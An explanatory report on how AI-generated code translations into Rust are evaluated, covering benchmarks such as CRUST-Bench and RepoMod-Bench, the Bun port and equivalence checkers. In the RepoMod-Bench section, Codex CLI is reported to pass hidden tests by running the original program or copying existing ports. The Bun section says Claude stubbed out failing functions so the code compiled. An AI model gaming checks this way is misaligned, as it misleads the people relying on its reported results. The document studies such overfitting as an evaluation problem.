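The Rust compiler is a strict check. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) explains one of its central rules, that a program may have shared, read-only access to a value or exclusive access to change it, but not both at once. Rules like this exclude whole classes of memory error on every possible input, which no finite set of tests could do, but they do not ensure that the program computes the right answer.

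### One function from C to Rust

LTRE, one of the 100 projects, has a function called `bitset_get`. A bitset records which numbers belong to a set by using one bit for each number. In C, a function with this job might look like this:

```c
bool bitset_get(const uint8_t *set, uint8_t i) {
    return set[i / 8] >> (i % 8) & 1;
}
```

The function finds the byte that covers the number i, shifts the right bit to the end and returns it. The type `uint8_t *` is only a memory address, so the compiler cannot tell how many bytes follow. The hand-written Rust interface renames the function `bitset_test`. A simplified entry could be:

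```rust
pub fn bitset_test(set: &[u8; 32], i: u8) -> bool {
    unimplemented!()
}
```

This type fixes the length at 32 bytes, enough for all 256 possible values of i, so no call can read past the end. The placeholder `unimplemented!()` compiles but stops the program if it runs. The model has to replace it with working code, which a test like the following would then check:

```rust
#[test]
fn finds_member() {
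    let mut set = [0u8; 32];
    set[1] = 0b0000_0100; // the set contains only 10
    assert!(bitset_test(&set, 10));
    assert!(!bitset_test(&set, 11));
}
```

The faithful translation `set[i as usize / 8] >> (i % 8) & 1 == 1` passes the test, but so does `set[i as usize / 8] == 1 << (i % 8)`, which is true only if i is the sole member in its byte. The second version wrongly reports that 10 is absent when the set also contains 12. A better test would be easy to write, because running the C function on the larger set gives the expected result.

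### Scores with and without repair

In the 2025 results, no model passed more than 22 of the 100 projects in a single attempt. CRUST-Bench also tested three rounds of repair, in which a model received the compiler's error messages, either alone or with the failing tests.

| Projects that build / pass | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 35 / 19 | 43 / 22 | 32 / 15 | 18 / 7 |
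| With compiler feedback | 68 / 31 | 78 / 29 | 69 / 28 | 52 / 18 |
| With test feedback | 63 / 48 | 65 / 40 | 54 / 37 | 42 / 22 |

Compiler messages helped models write Rust that compiled much more than they helped them write Rust that was correct. With this feedback, 35 more of Claude Opus 4's projects compiled but only seven more passed the tests, which left 49 that compiled and failed. Models often left functions unfinished, typically when they reached the limit on the length of an answer. Even after repair, 27 of o3's translations had this problem.

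Test feedback raised o3's result from 31 to 48 passes, but the same tests both guided the repairs and determined the score. The instructions forbid a model to edit the tests, but it can still make a repair that works only for the tested cases. The 48 passes are therefore weaker evidence of correct translation than they would be on hidden tests, which some later benchmarks use.

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested newer models on 20 complex projects from the benchmark. The models translated one C file at a time, so the results are not comparable with the whole-project scores above. At first, 32.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's outputs passed the tests, and 61.0% passed after compiler feedback on the finished code. The researchers' method, which checks code while the model is writing it, cut the share of outputs with compiler errors from 7.5% to 2.6% but raised the pass rate only to 62.3%. More than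 a third of the outputs therefore compiled but failed the tests.

How a system organises the work can matter as much as the model. Farrukh and colleagues ran the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B on their 24 projects. It passed 6 with the benchmark's own repair procedure and 22 with ORBIT, which translates one function at a time, starting with those that others depend on, and checks that each is complete. ORBIT can also run the tests and repair failures, so its score has the same weakness as o3's score of 48.

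### What a pass leaves open

CRUST-Bench measured test coverage on 25 of its C projects and found that the tests did not run some of the code, such as example programs. It argues that the tests are representative because models usually got a group of related functions all right or all wrong. This argument is partly circular, since an incomplete set of tests would miss a small error in a single function.

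Such errors do occur. The US defence research agency DARPA runs TRACTOR, a programme for translating C to Rust, and hides its official tests from the translation systems. Farrukh and colleagues tried ORBIT on 13 of the hardest TRACTOR programs and wrote their own tests for the repair stage. Nine translations passed all the official tests. One passed only 75% of them because it used Rust's `write_all`, which writes every byte it receives, in place of C's `fputs`, which stops at the first zero byte. Another passed only 62.5% because it calculated powers with 32-bit numbers where C uses 64-bit ones, which slightly changed some boundary values.

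Ordinary pass-or-fail tests do not measure speed either. *Where Does the Performance Go?* (2026) compares the speed of C projects and their mechanical Rust translations on identical inputs.

Code can also pass tests while being unsafe and hard to read. C2Rust, a rule-based translator, turned the 1,162 lines of the Remimu project into 5,399 lines of Rust. In Farrukh and colleagues' trial, this version passed its tests, although 97.4% of its lines were unsafe. CRUST-Bench's interfaces exclude most output of this kind because they require safe types. But the compiler accepts `unsafe` blocks inside a function, and only the instructions forbid them. When Qwen3-Coder translated the radio library libm17 with the benchmark's procedure, 4% of the Rust lines were unsafe.

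Intel describes a one-line setting that makes compilation fail if a project contains any unsafe code. Adding it to CRUST-Bench would close this gap but could wrongly reject some translations. Farrukh and colleagues found that some of the supposedly safe interfaces, including the one for libm17, contain global variables that any part of the program can change. Rust code can use these only inside `unsafe` blocks, so the setting would reject any translation that used them.

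A fixed interface can also rule out a sound design. A translator might define a `BitSet` type with a method called `contains`, but tests that call `bitset_test` would not compile with it. This is fairer than the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified, whose tests required a function name that the issue never mentioned, because a CRUST-Bench model can see the names it has to use. However, the benchmark measures how well a model completes someone else's design, and choosing the design is a large part of a real translation. ORBIT can also generate its own interfaces, and with them it again passed 22 of the 24 projects. The matching scores do not show that the two sets of translations are equally good, because in this mode ORBIT also translates the tests.

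### RustRepoTrans: one function in an existing project

Ou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RustRepoTrans*, avoided translating tests by using projects that people had already rewritten in Rust. They searched GitHub for Rust versions of C, Java and Python projects and picked the Rust functions that the projects' own tests cover. For each, a text search found ten candidates in the original project, GPT-4o chose the equivalent function, and two of the researchers checked the choice. This produced 375 tasks. In each, a model receives the source function, the signature of the Rust function and the parts of the Rust project that the function depends on.

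The two versions of a project often differ in design. In one Python project, the function `mess_ratio` takes a `debug` argument that switches on extra messages. The Rust version has no such argument and uses a global logging setting instead. A line-by-line translation of the Python code would not fit the Rust project.

DeepSeek-R1, the best of seven models, solved 51.5% of the RustRepoTrans tasks in one attempt, compared with 73.7% of 300 tasks from CodeTransOcean, an earlier benchmark of self-contained programs. One round of debugging raised these scores to 62.1% and 89.0%, which widened the gap. The missing context may not account for the whole difference, because the two benchmarks draw on different kinds of code. The RustRepoTrans functions are on average only a third as long as the CodeTransOcean programs, so length does not explain the lower scores. The errors do suggest that context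 matters, since 63.5% of those that prevented compilation arose because a model assumed that functions or variables worked the same way in both projects.

RustRepoTrans also showed differences between models that scored about the same on the easier tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 74.3% on CodeTransOcean, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1, but only 43.5% on RustRepoTrans. These scores are now out of date, since the newest of the seven models dates from May 2025. Newer models may also have been trained on the answers, because the Rust versions are public.

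The compiler rejected most of the failed translations. Of the seven models' 1,748 failures, 1,614 did not compile and 134 compiled but failed a test. Since about 880 translations passed, the tests rejected roughly 13% of the code that reached them. Either most of that code was correct or the tests missed many mistakes. Ou and colleagues report test coverage above 90%, but this figure is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The question matters more for current models because most of their code compiles when they have compiler feedback, so the tests determine their scores.

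## Translating whole programs: RepoMod-Bench and the port of Bun

A library's tests call functions inside its code, so whoever translates the library must also translate the tests or fix the new interface in advance. A complete program avoids this problem if people use it only from outside. For example, the command-line tool jq extracts values from JSON, a common text format for data:

```
echo '{"name": "Ada", "born": 1815}' | ./jq '.born'
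```

A test of this command checks that the program prints `1815` and exits with code 0, which signals success. The original jq is written in C. To test a Go translation, an evaluator only has to replace `./jq` with the name of the new program. Web services can be tested the same way, because a test can send a request over the network and compare the response with the expected one.

The same test suite can therefore check both the original program and its translation. The evaluator can run it on the original first, and any test that fails there is wrong or unreliable. However, these tests check only behavior visible through the interface, so unreadable or unsafe code can still pass.

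### How RepoMod-Bench works

*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) contains 21 open-source projects in eight languages, with 1.6 million lines of code and 11,616 tests. The researchers, at the company Modelcode AI, chose actively maintained projects that had a command line or web interface and a substantial set of tests for it. The interface requirement excluded graphical programs and libraries. The projects range from a 14-line web service to qalculate, a calculator with 211,000 lines of C++.

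Li and colleagues converted the projects' own tests to a common format and removed those that depend on the implementation, such as tests of debugging features. The original program then had to pass every remaining test. This check catches expected results that contradict the original program's behavior, but not behavior that the tests fail to cover. The website generator Hugo has 74 tests for 122,000 lines of code, while the calculator bc has 1,938 for 117,000, so a high pass rate would be weaker evidence of a faithful translation for Hugo than for bc.

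An agent receives the source code, an empty directory, and the commands for building and running the new program. Unlike in CRUST-Bench, it can choose how to organise the new code. It works alone for up to four hours. A script then builds the program and runs the tests, which the agent has not seen.

### Pass rates and project size

Li and colleagues ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.2. They also ran the open-source agent OpenCode with each model. The table shows the average percentage of hidden tests that each combination passed.

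| Lines in the original | Projects | Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | Codex CLI, GPT-5.2 | OpenCode, Opus 4.5 | OpenCode, GPT-5.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 3 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 91.3 |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 6 | 79.1 | 64.5 | 56.9 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| 50,000 and over | 12 | 19.7 | 4.3 | 20.3 | 16.8 | 15.3 |
| All | 21 | 48.2 | 30.4 | 42.0 | 43.0 | 40.9 |

Nearly all the translations compiled, including those of the largest projects, so the low scores reflect missing or wrong behaviour. The agents often stopped early, and the average run took between 16 and 39 minutes of the four hours allowed. Codex CLI wrote 1,059 lines of Rust for Hugo and 773 for uncrustify, a code formatter with 162,000 lines. For the to-do manager taskwarrior, agents typically implemented 10 to 12 of more than 52 commands. The scores on large projects therefore measure how much the agents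 attempted as well as how well they translated.

Large projects also tend to be harder in other ways. Qalculate needs a system for symbolic algebra, and no agent produced much more than basic arithmetic. Hugo relies on Go's own template language, which no Rust library fully supports. Differences between languages also caused failures in smaller projects. The tool gitleaks uses text patterns to search code for leaked passwords, and Go and Rust accept slightly different patterns. Both agents using Opus 4.5 passed over 91% of its tests, while both using GPT-5.2 passed under 6%.

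A single mistake can ruin a good translation's score. OpenCode with Opus 4.5 wrote 3,241 lines of Go for tokei, a tool that counts lines of code, but the translation's counts were off by one, so it failed 96% of the tests. In an earlier experiment, Claude Code's translation of tokei passed 7.6% of the tests after one session. After four more sessions on the same code, still without Claude Code seeing the tests, it passed 96.4%. The same procedure raised the taskwarrior score only from 19.9% to 21.1%, because most of the program was still missing.

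Both models date from late 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The software around a model also affects its score. With GPT-5.2, OpenCode scored 12.6 points higher than Codex CLI.

### Overfitting to visible tests

Li and colleagues hid the tests to prevent test-driven overfitting, in which an agent writes code to pass the tests it can see instead of preserving the program's behaviour. The agent can store the expected answers, or add a special case for each failing test and still handle similar inputs incorrectly.

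Even genuine repairs can make a test score less accurate while improving the translation. Suppose a program has 1,000 behaviours, of which the tests check 600, and a first translation gets 70% of both the tested and the untested ones right. It passes 420 of 600 tests, so its score of 70% is accurate. If the agent can see the failures and properly repairs every tested behaviour, the score rises to 100%. But 120 of the 400 untested behaviours are still wrong, so only 88% of the program's behaviours are correct.

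RepoMod-Bench kept its tests out of the agents' working directories, but the tests come from public projects, and the agents had network access to download packages. Some of the programs also have public ports, such as gojq, a Go version of jq, and a model may have seen these in training.

Hidden tests do not prevent every kind of cheating either. In a trial on ten projects, Codex CLI passed 99.5% of the tests, but only three of its ten programs were real translations. Five ran the original program and returned its output, and two used external libraries or copied existing projects. Codex wrote in its reasoning about jq that running the original "feels like cheating", but then ran it. Claude Code attempted real translations of nine of the ten projects.

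Tests of outside behaviour cannot detect such a wrapper, because it behaves like the original program. Li and colleagues explicitly banned these shortcuts in the instructions, with a score of zero for violations, and report that the shortcuts stopped. An evaluator could also remove the original program before running the tests, which would make wrappers fail but not copies of someone else's port.

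### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring

RepoMod-Bench scores a project by the share of tests passed, whereas CRUST-Bench counts a project only if every test passes. The scoring rule can change how agents rank. Codex CLI has the lowest average in the table, but it passed every test on five projects, more than any other agent. Claude Code and OpenCode with GPT-5.2 each did so on four, and OpenCode with Opus 4.5 on two. No agent passed every test on a project of more than 20,000 lines.

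All-or-nothing scoring can also make steady progress look like a sudden leap. Suppose a project has 500 tests and a translation passes each one independently with probability p. The probability of passing all 500 is p^500, which is 0.7% at p = 0.99 and 61% at p = 0.999. The average share of tests passed rises by only 0.9 percentage points. Real tests are not independent, as the line-counting mistake in tokei showed, so the jump would usually be smaller.

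*Skeleton-Guided-Translation* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduces TransRepo-bench, a benchmark that gives partial credit even to projects that do not compile. It contains 13 small Java projects, of 351 to 1,605 lines, to be translated into C#. Each comes with a skeleton, a C# version in which every function has the right name and types but only a trivial body, such as `return 0`. A model fills in the bodies. For each test, a script copies only the translated functions that the test needs into a fresh skeleton and builds it, so compiler errors in other functions cannot affect the result.

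When Zhang and colleagues built GPT-4o's translations as whole projects, 11 of the 13 failed to compile and scored zero. When they scored the tests separately, ten projects scored above zero and the average was 21.5%. Developers can use the separate results to see which parts already work, but they can't tell from the 21.5% average that most of the programs don't compile and so can't be used. Scoring tests separately is also laborious, because GPT-4o's skeletons mostly failed to compile at first and people spent between 25 minutes and four and a half hours correcting each one.

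Neither kind of score is enough for someone who wants to replace a working program, because users expect the replacement to do everything the original did, including things nobody thought to test.

### The port of Bun

Bun runs JavaScript and its typed variant TypeScript outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory leaks and crashes were a constant problem. In May 2026 he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to port about 535,000 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in presenting the port as a success.

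Bun's test suite was already independent of Zig because it consists of TypeScript programs that Bun runs. The same tests could therefore be run on the Rust version without being translated. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks.

Sumner began with a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust and a trial on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude, working at once, then translated all 1,448 Zig files while keeping the original structure. None of the code worked at that stage. Splitting it into separate Rust packages exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. The copies fixed these, got basic commands running, and then turned to the tests.

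On the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. After another day and a half, every test passed on Linux. On 14 May the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the port into Bun's main code. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he checked by hand that they were running.

At least one test failure during the port was a false rejection. The test required Bun to report an error when a configuration file contained 25,000 nested tables, because the Zig version ran out of stack space. The Rust version used less stack space and read the file correctly, so it failed the test. Somebody had to change either the test or the program to make the test pass.

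Besides the tests, two further copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to look for faults. One found code that compiled and looked plausible but freed memory while a library was still using it. The reviewers also helped to stop a kind of overfitting to the compiler. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude at first replaced many faulty functions with empty ones, so he told the reviewers to reject changes that needed a long comment to justify a workaround. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, but nobody read all of it.

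After the merge, his team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and began continuous fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes and other faults. By July, 100 billion runs of Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

### What the tests missed

By July, before the first stable release, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and failed in the Rust one. His team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different.

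In Zig, for example, `assert` always evaluates the expression inside it, whereas Rust's `debug_assert!` is removed from release builds along with its contents. One such expression added a file to a list that Bun uses for live page updates. The port therefore worked in debug builds, but some updates failed in release builds. Only a test that ran a release build under the conditions that triggered the failure could have caught this bug.

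Another regression appeared only at scale. Claude had left a provisional value in the code, which cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. A third regression occurred when a text ended with a stray byte, which the Zig version ignored and the Rust version treated as a fatal error.

Another fault might never have produced a wrong output. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a user reported in May that the function `PathString::init` could produce references to memory that was no longer valid. This is undefined behaviour, which means the language does not guarantee what the program will do. Rust's compiler normally prevents it except in code marked `unsafe`, but this function lacked that mark. The tool Miri can detect undefined behaviour while a program runs, but only in the particular execution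 it observes, according to Rust's documentation for the tool.

The port had been in use for two months before its stable release. Sumner writes that Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to the Rust version in June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) supports the claim that Claude Code had switched, since he found the version number 1.4.0 in his own copy of Claude Code when the newest public version of Bun was still 1.3.14. Use in one product with few noticeable problems is some evidence of reliability, but Claude Code uses only part of what Bun can do.

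Bun 1.4 came out on 20 August. Its release notes, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), list fixes for over 2,900 issues and many new features besides the port, so it is difficult to count the port's errors from later bug reports. For instance, the notes for version 1.4.2 describe a regression that stopped some programs from loading, but version 1.4.1 introduced it, not the port.

### Critics and replies

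The case for merging a million lines that no person had fully read was that the tests would catch any mistakes. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks why anyone should trust those tests with the new code when they had not prevented the bugs that made Sumner want to leave Zig. He also disputes Sumner's claim that Bun's developers had been fuzzing the Zig version around the clock. Kelley says they had told his team that they were not fuzzing anything.

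The contradiction is only partial. To be useful for checking a port, a test suite has to detect changes in behaviour. It can do that without exposing old bugs, which a faithful port would copy anyway. But a gap in the tests that hides an old bug can also hide a new one, and the 19 regressions show that the suite had such gaps. A model may also make mistakes that a developer who knows the code would not, as happened in test-based program repair.

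AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port by citing its procedure, including the written guide, the trial run, the reviewers and the tests on several platforms. This answers the charge of carelessness better than Kelley's question, because the reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code and may have missed some of the same mistakes.

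A comparison published by Prisma, whose cloud service runs on Bun, suggests that the port achieved its main purpose. One script made the last Zig version use more and more memory, passing 900 mebibytes after about 96 rounds. In the Rust version, the same script stayed below about 118 mebibytes for 4,096 rounds. The translation is better here because its memory use differs from the original's, so a test that required identical memory use would have rejected the improvement.

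Shortly before the release, Piirainen objected in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the many `unsafe` blocks cast doubt on the promised memory safety. Sumner counted in July that about 4% of the Rust code was inside such blocks. A mistake in one can cause memory errors in the code around it, but the Rust version is still an improvement because the Zig version had no comparable compiler protection anywhere. Piirainen also criticised repeated delays and a backlog of more than 5,000 proposed changes, which are evidence about how the project is run rather than whether the translation is correct.

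### Tests for measuring and tests for building

Bun is two and a half times as large as qalculate, on which the best agent in RepoMod-Bench passed 19.5% of the tests. Sumner had a newer model and spent 11 days supervising it. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. His agents could also see all the tests and keep working until every one passed. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, so the port does not show how the same model would score on RepoMod-Bench.

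Li and colleagues hid their tests because they wanted to measure how well agents translate. Sumner wanted a working program, and hiding tests would only have left faults in place for longer. But his 100% pass rate measures very little, because he had decided not to merge the port until every test passed. Any port he merged would have had the same score, however many faults the tests missed.

An engineer who wants to estimate how many faults remain needs tests that did not guide the work. One option is to hold back a random tenth of the tests until the end. If 2% of those fail, a similar share of comparable untested behaviour is probably wrong too. The engineer can then use the held-back tests to fix those faults. Another option is to use a test suite from another project. Bun is meant to replace Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript, and it now runs many of Node's own tests on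 every change. Version 1.4 passed 403 of the 415 tests for web connections. These tests, too, stop being independent evidence once developers use them to guide repairs.

A third option is to compare the port with the original on new inputs. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) presented a port of Microsoft's TypeScript checker, which finds type errors in code before it runs. The port passes all 51,210 official conformance tests, but Sumner writes that they "aren't enough" for a program this complex. His team therefore misconfigured 72 popular projects, for example by removing the packages they depend on, so that the checkers would have many errors to report. Both checkers had to report the same errors, with the same error code, line and column. In Anthropic's TypeScript library, all 596 errors matched.

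## Checking a translation against its source: Oxidizer and MatchFixAgent

Sumner used differential testing to compare the two TypeScript checkers. To test a translation this way, an evaluator has to generate inputs, convert each one to the other language, and decide which differences in the results matter. A mistake at any of these steps can cause a wrong verdict.

### One function in three languages

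This function in Go, a language developed at Google, returns the midpoint of two 32-bit whole numbers:

```go
func midpoint(a, b int32) int32 {
    return (a + b) / 2
}
```

A literal Rust translation also computes `(a + b) / 2`. A Python one computes `(a + b) // 2`, where `//` is division for whole numbers. All the versions agree on the small positive numbers that a developer would probably test, but not on every input:

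| Inputs | Go | Rust, debug build | Rust, release build | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| −1 and −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2,000,000,000 twice | −147,483,648 | stops with an error | −147,483,648 | 2,000,000,000 |

In the second row, the exact answer is −1.5. Go and Rust drop the fraction, while Python rounds down. In the third row, the sum is too large for 32 bits. Go and Rust's release builds wrap it round to a negative number, while Rust's debug builds check for overflow and stop. Python gives the exact sum because its whole numbers have no upper limit.

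A fuzzer that draws both inputs evenly from all 32-bit integers would find the overflow quickly, because about a quarter of the sums overflow. Whether the overflow matters depends on the rest of the program. If `midpoint` only ever receives positions in a list of a million entries, neither difference can occur. If it can receive inputs around two billion, a test that requires identical results would reject the Python version, even though it returns the true midpoint and the Go original does not.

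### Oxidizer: replaying recorded calls

Zhang, David and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models*, present Oxidizer, a tool that translates Go projects into Rust. Oxidizer adds logging to every Go function, runs the project's unit tests, which are small tests of individual functions, and records each function's inputs and outputs in JSON, along with any changes to its arguments or to global variables. The model Claude 3 Sonnet then translates the project piece by piece, starting with the pieces that others depend on.

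Oxidizer also checks that the recorded values can pass from Go to Rust and back unchanged. In an example adapted from a banking library, a Go list can be `nil`, meaning absent. The model first used a Rust list type that cannot represent an absent list, so the check failed. In its next attempt, it wrapped the list in Rust's `Option` type, which allows a value to be absent.

Finally, Oxidizer runs each Rust function on its recorded inputs and counts it as validated if every output matches the Go function's. During this test, the Rust function uses the original Go versions of any other functions it calls, so their translations cannot cause it to fail. If the Go function returned an error, the Rust function must also return an error, but it can be a different one.

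Zhang and colleagues tried Oxidizer on eight open-source projects, the largest with about 9,700 lines and 780 functions. On average, 98% of a project's functions compiled and 73% were valid by this test. The valid share ranged from 63% to 86%. These averages count every project equally, whatever its size, and about 68% of all 1,389 functions were valid.

A validated function matches the original on the inputs that the unit tests produced, but may differ on others. The remaining 27% can include correct translations, so it isn't an error rate. A function with no recorded inputs fails automatically, and in one project the tests reached only 62% of the functions. Oxidizer also correctly translated code that shuffles a list, but two random shuffles rarely match, so a correct translation like this can fail validation. Oxidizer replaced functions that did not compile with calls to the Go code.

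Missing tests explain little of the shortfall in the banking library. The tests reached 95% of its functions and 96% of the functions compiled, but only 65% passed validation, so roughly a quarter compiled and had tests but did not pass. Zhang and colleagues found that some such failures came from real translation errors, including calls to the wrong function and wrong operators. A newer model would probably make fewer of these errors, but it would not fill the gaps in the tests.

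### Missed inputs and impossible inputs

Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *MATCHFIXAGENT*, make two complaints about how earlier tools choose inputs. The first is that unit tests omit important inputs, so wrong translations pass. For example, Oxidizer validated the translation of a function that counts the insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into another. The Go version counts characters, but the Rust version counts bytes. The counts match for plain English text, which is all the project's tests used, but a single emoji takes up four bytes.

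*Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) points out that many test suites used to judge translations have low coverage or contain tests without assertions, which can detect a crash but not a wrong answer.

The other complaint is that fuzzing produces invalid inputs and so rejects correct translations. Suppose a C function takes an array and its length. A fuzzer that chooses the two independently may pass an array of 5 numbers with a length of 50, a call the real program might never make. The C code then reads past the end of the array, while the Rust code stops with an error.

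In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) ran VERT, an earlier tool that combines random testing with an exhaustive search of short executions, on translations they had proved correct. VERT accepted 152 and reported a difference for 120, so it wrongly rejected 44% of those on which it reached a verdict. Invalid inputs caused 65 of the false rejections. Another 32 arose because VERT required identical outputs even where C leaves the result open, and 23 because it altered the code incorrectly before comparing it.

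### MatchFixAgent: letting a model choose the inputs

MatchFixAgent uses a language model to look for inputs that matter. It works in three stages:

1. Six analyses compare the two functions' control flow, data flow, inputs and outputs, library calls, error handling and specifications.
2. A coding agent uses these analyses to write and run tests in both languages. If it finds an error, it tries to repair the translation.
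3. A verdict agent reviews the analyses and the test results and decides whether the functions are equivalent.

On the text-comparison function, the coding agent wrote a test with non-English characters, and MatchFixAgent correctly rejected the translation.

Ibrahimzada and colleagues ran MatchFixAgent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 2,219 pairs of functions from 24 projects. They compared its verdicts with those of Oxidizer and two similar tools, AlphaTrans and Skel, and with the results of the project tests in RustRepoTrans. MatchFixAgent reached a verdict on 99.2% of the pairs, at an average cost of $1.22. The earlier methods reached a verdict on 71.6%. When both MatchFixAgent and the earlier method reached a verdict, they disagreed in 27.2% of cases. Two of the researchers judged a sample of 145 disagreements and found MatchFixAgent right in 88, or 60.7%.

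| Earlier method | Languages | Verdicts that differed | MatchFixAgent right, in judged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxidizer | Go to Rust | 36.3% | 84.1% |
| AlphaTrans | Java to Python | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Skel | Python to JavaScript | 20.7% | 53.5% |
| RustRepoTrans | C, Java and Python to Rust | 19.8% | 12.5% |

MatchFixAgent did badly on RustRepoTrans partly because people had redesigned some of the code when they rewrote it in Rust. In one pair, the C function checks for a missing value and returns a copy of a folder's name. The Rust function does neither, so MatchFixAgent judged the two not equivalent. The human judges disagreed, because Rust's types ensure that the value exists and that the caller cannot change it. The researchers also excluded 11 disagreements in which MatchFixAgent was technically right, because the accepted Rust function did behave differently from its source.

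Of the 88 mistakes by earlier methods, 42 came from inadequate unit tests and 27 from faulty conversion of values between languages. Oxidizer, for example, turned some Go characters into different Rust ones. MatchFixAgent made 57 mistakes. Of these, 30 were hallucinations, or false claims by the model, and seven came from inputs that could never occur, a fault its developers criticise in fuzzing.

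The researchers also checked 110 verdicts on which MatchFixAgent and an earlier method agreed, and found that both methods were wrong in four. Together with the judged disagreements, this suggests that on pairs where both methods reached a verdict, MatchFixAgent was right about 87% of the time, compared with 81% for the earlier methods. These estimates are rough because the samples gave small projects disproportionate weight.

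### When the source is the wrong oracle

If the source program has a bug, a translation that matches it has the bug too. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,653 C programs, written as solutions to programming problems, with ESBMC, a tool that explores a program's possible executions up to a set limit. ESBMC found 10,375 potential vulnerabilities, including 6,209 buffer overflows and out-of-bounds array accesses and 2,859 arithmetic overflows. About 70% of the programs had at least one potential vulnerability.

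Six language models then translated the programs into Rust. Three automatic checkers for memory errors and undefined behaviour reported no vulnerabilities in the translations. Safe Rust checks array accesses at run time and stops the program if one is out of range, so a flaw that could corrupt memory in C usually becomes a crash. A differential test would report the crash as a difference from the C program, even though crashing is safer.

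Arithmetic overflows often remained after translation. Rust has functions such as `checked_add` that detect them, but only 0.15% of the correct translations used any. A translation that can still overflow would usually pass a differential test, because a Rust release build wraps the number around, just as the compiled C program typically does.

When translating a data structure, GPT-4o turned a loop that counts down into one that never runs. Farrukh and colleagues describe the crash in this translation as a vulnerability carried over from the C code, but the code they print shows that the mistake is new. They could not check every translation by hand, so they inspected only overflows and missing pointers that way. The study therefore does not establish how many of the 10,375 flaws survived.

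### Undefined behaviour

For some inputs, a C program has no correct result to preserve. If `midpoint` were a C function, adding two billion to itself would be undefined behaviour. One compiler might wrap the number round, and another might simplify the code on the assumption that overflow never happens. An evaluator who records one compiler's output and requires the translation to match it is testing for a result that the C standard doesn't require.

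Kim and colleagues therefore require refinement instead of equality. Let B(P) be the set of behaviours that a program P allows. A Rust program R refines a C program C if

B(R) ⊆ B(C)

The Rust program has to produce the same result as the C program where C defines a single one. Where C's behaviour is undefined, B(C) contains every possible behaviour, so the Rust program may wrap the number, stop with an error or return the true midpoint. Refinement therefore avoids falsely rejecting translations that handle the overflow differently, but it also permits one that keeps the overflow. A developer who wants the bug fixed has to require that separately.

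### Proofs for small programs

No general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent, but proofs for particular translations have become practical. Kim and colleagues built R2C2, which compiles the C and Rust versions to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that compilers for both languages can produce. An AI agent then writes a proof of refinement, and the proof assistant Rocq checks it, so the proof can be relied on without trusting the agent.

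R2C2 proved 486 of 519 translations correct, and its proofs cover loops of any length. A verdict took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. Seven translations used features that R2C2 does not support, and for the other 26 it produced inputs on which the compiled versions differed. Only three of these 26 differences exposed real errors. The other 23 arose because the C compiler had turned undefined behaviour into a definite result.

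One of the real errors appears only with a text of more than four billion characters. The C function stores the text's length in 32 bits, so it records a text of 2³² + 3 characters as having length 3 and processes only three characters. The Rust version also allocates space for three characters, but then loops over the whole text and crashes. The other two errors concern running out of memory, a case many developers would ignore.

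The programs averaged only 13 lines. When the researchers tried R2C2 on a 312-line image-compression library, it took 12.6 hours to prove the translation of the function that reads a file and 7.0 hours for the one that writes it. The proofs also depend on assumptions about how library functions behave and which inputs are valid. For each of the 519 programs, the researchers decided by hand whether to restrict the inputs, for instance to positive numbers. A wrong restriction could exclude an input on which the translation fails.

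*Heimdall* (2026) applies formal proof to eBPF programs, small programs that run inside an operating system's kernel. It accepts a Rust translation only after proving it equivalent to the C original. Most other systems that translate C with language models still rely on fuzzing or generated tests.

### How TRACTOR judges translations

DARPA's TRACTOR programme also relies largely on tests. According to DARPA's *TRACTOR*, a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the research. Intel, one of the participants, describes the team's second set of 80 C projects, which have between 150 and 3,000 lines and use features that often cause memory errors. Experts wrote tests that compare the C and Rust versions. The tests cover only defined behaviour, so a translation does not have to reproduce what one C compiler happens to do with undefined behaviour. The number of tests varies widely, and some projects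 have only one.

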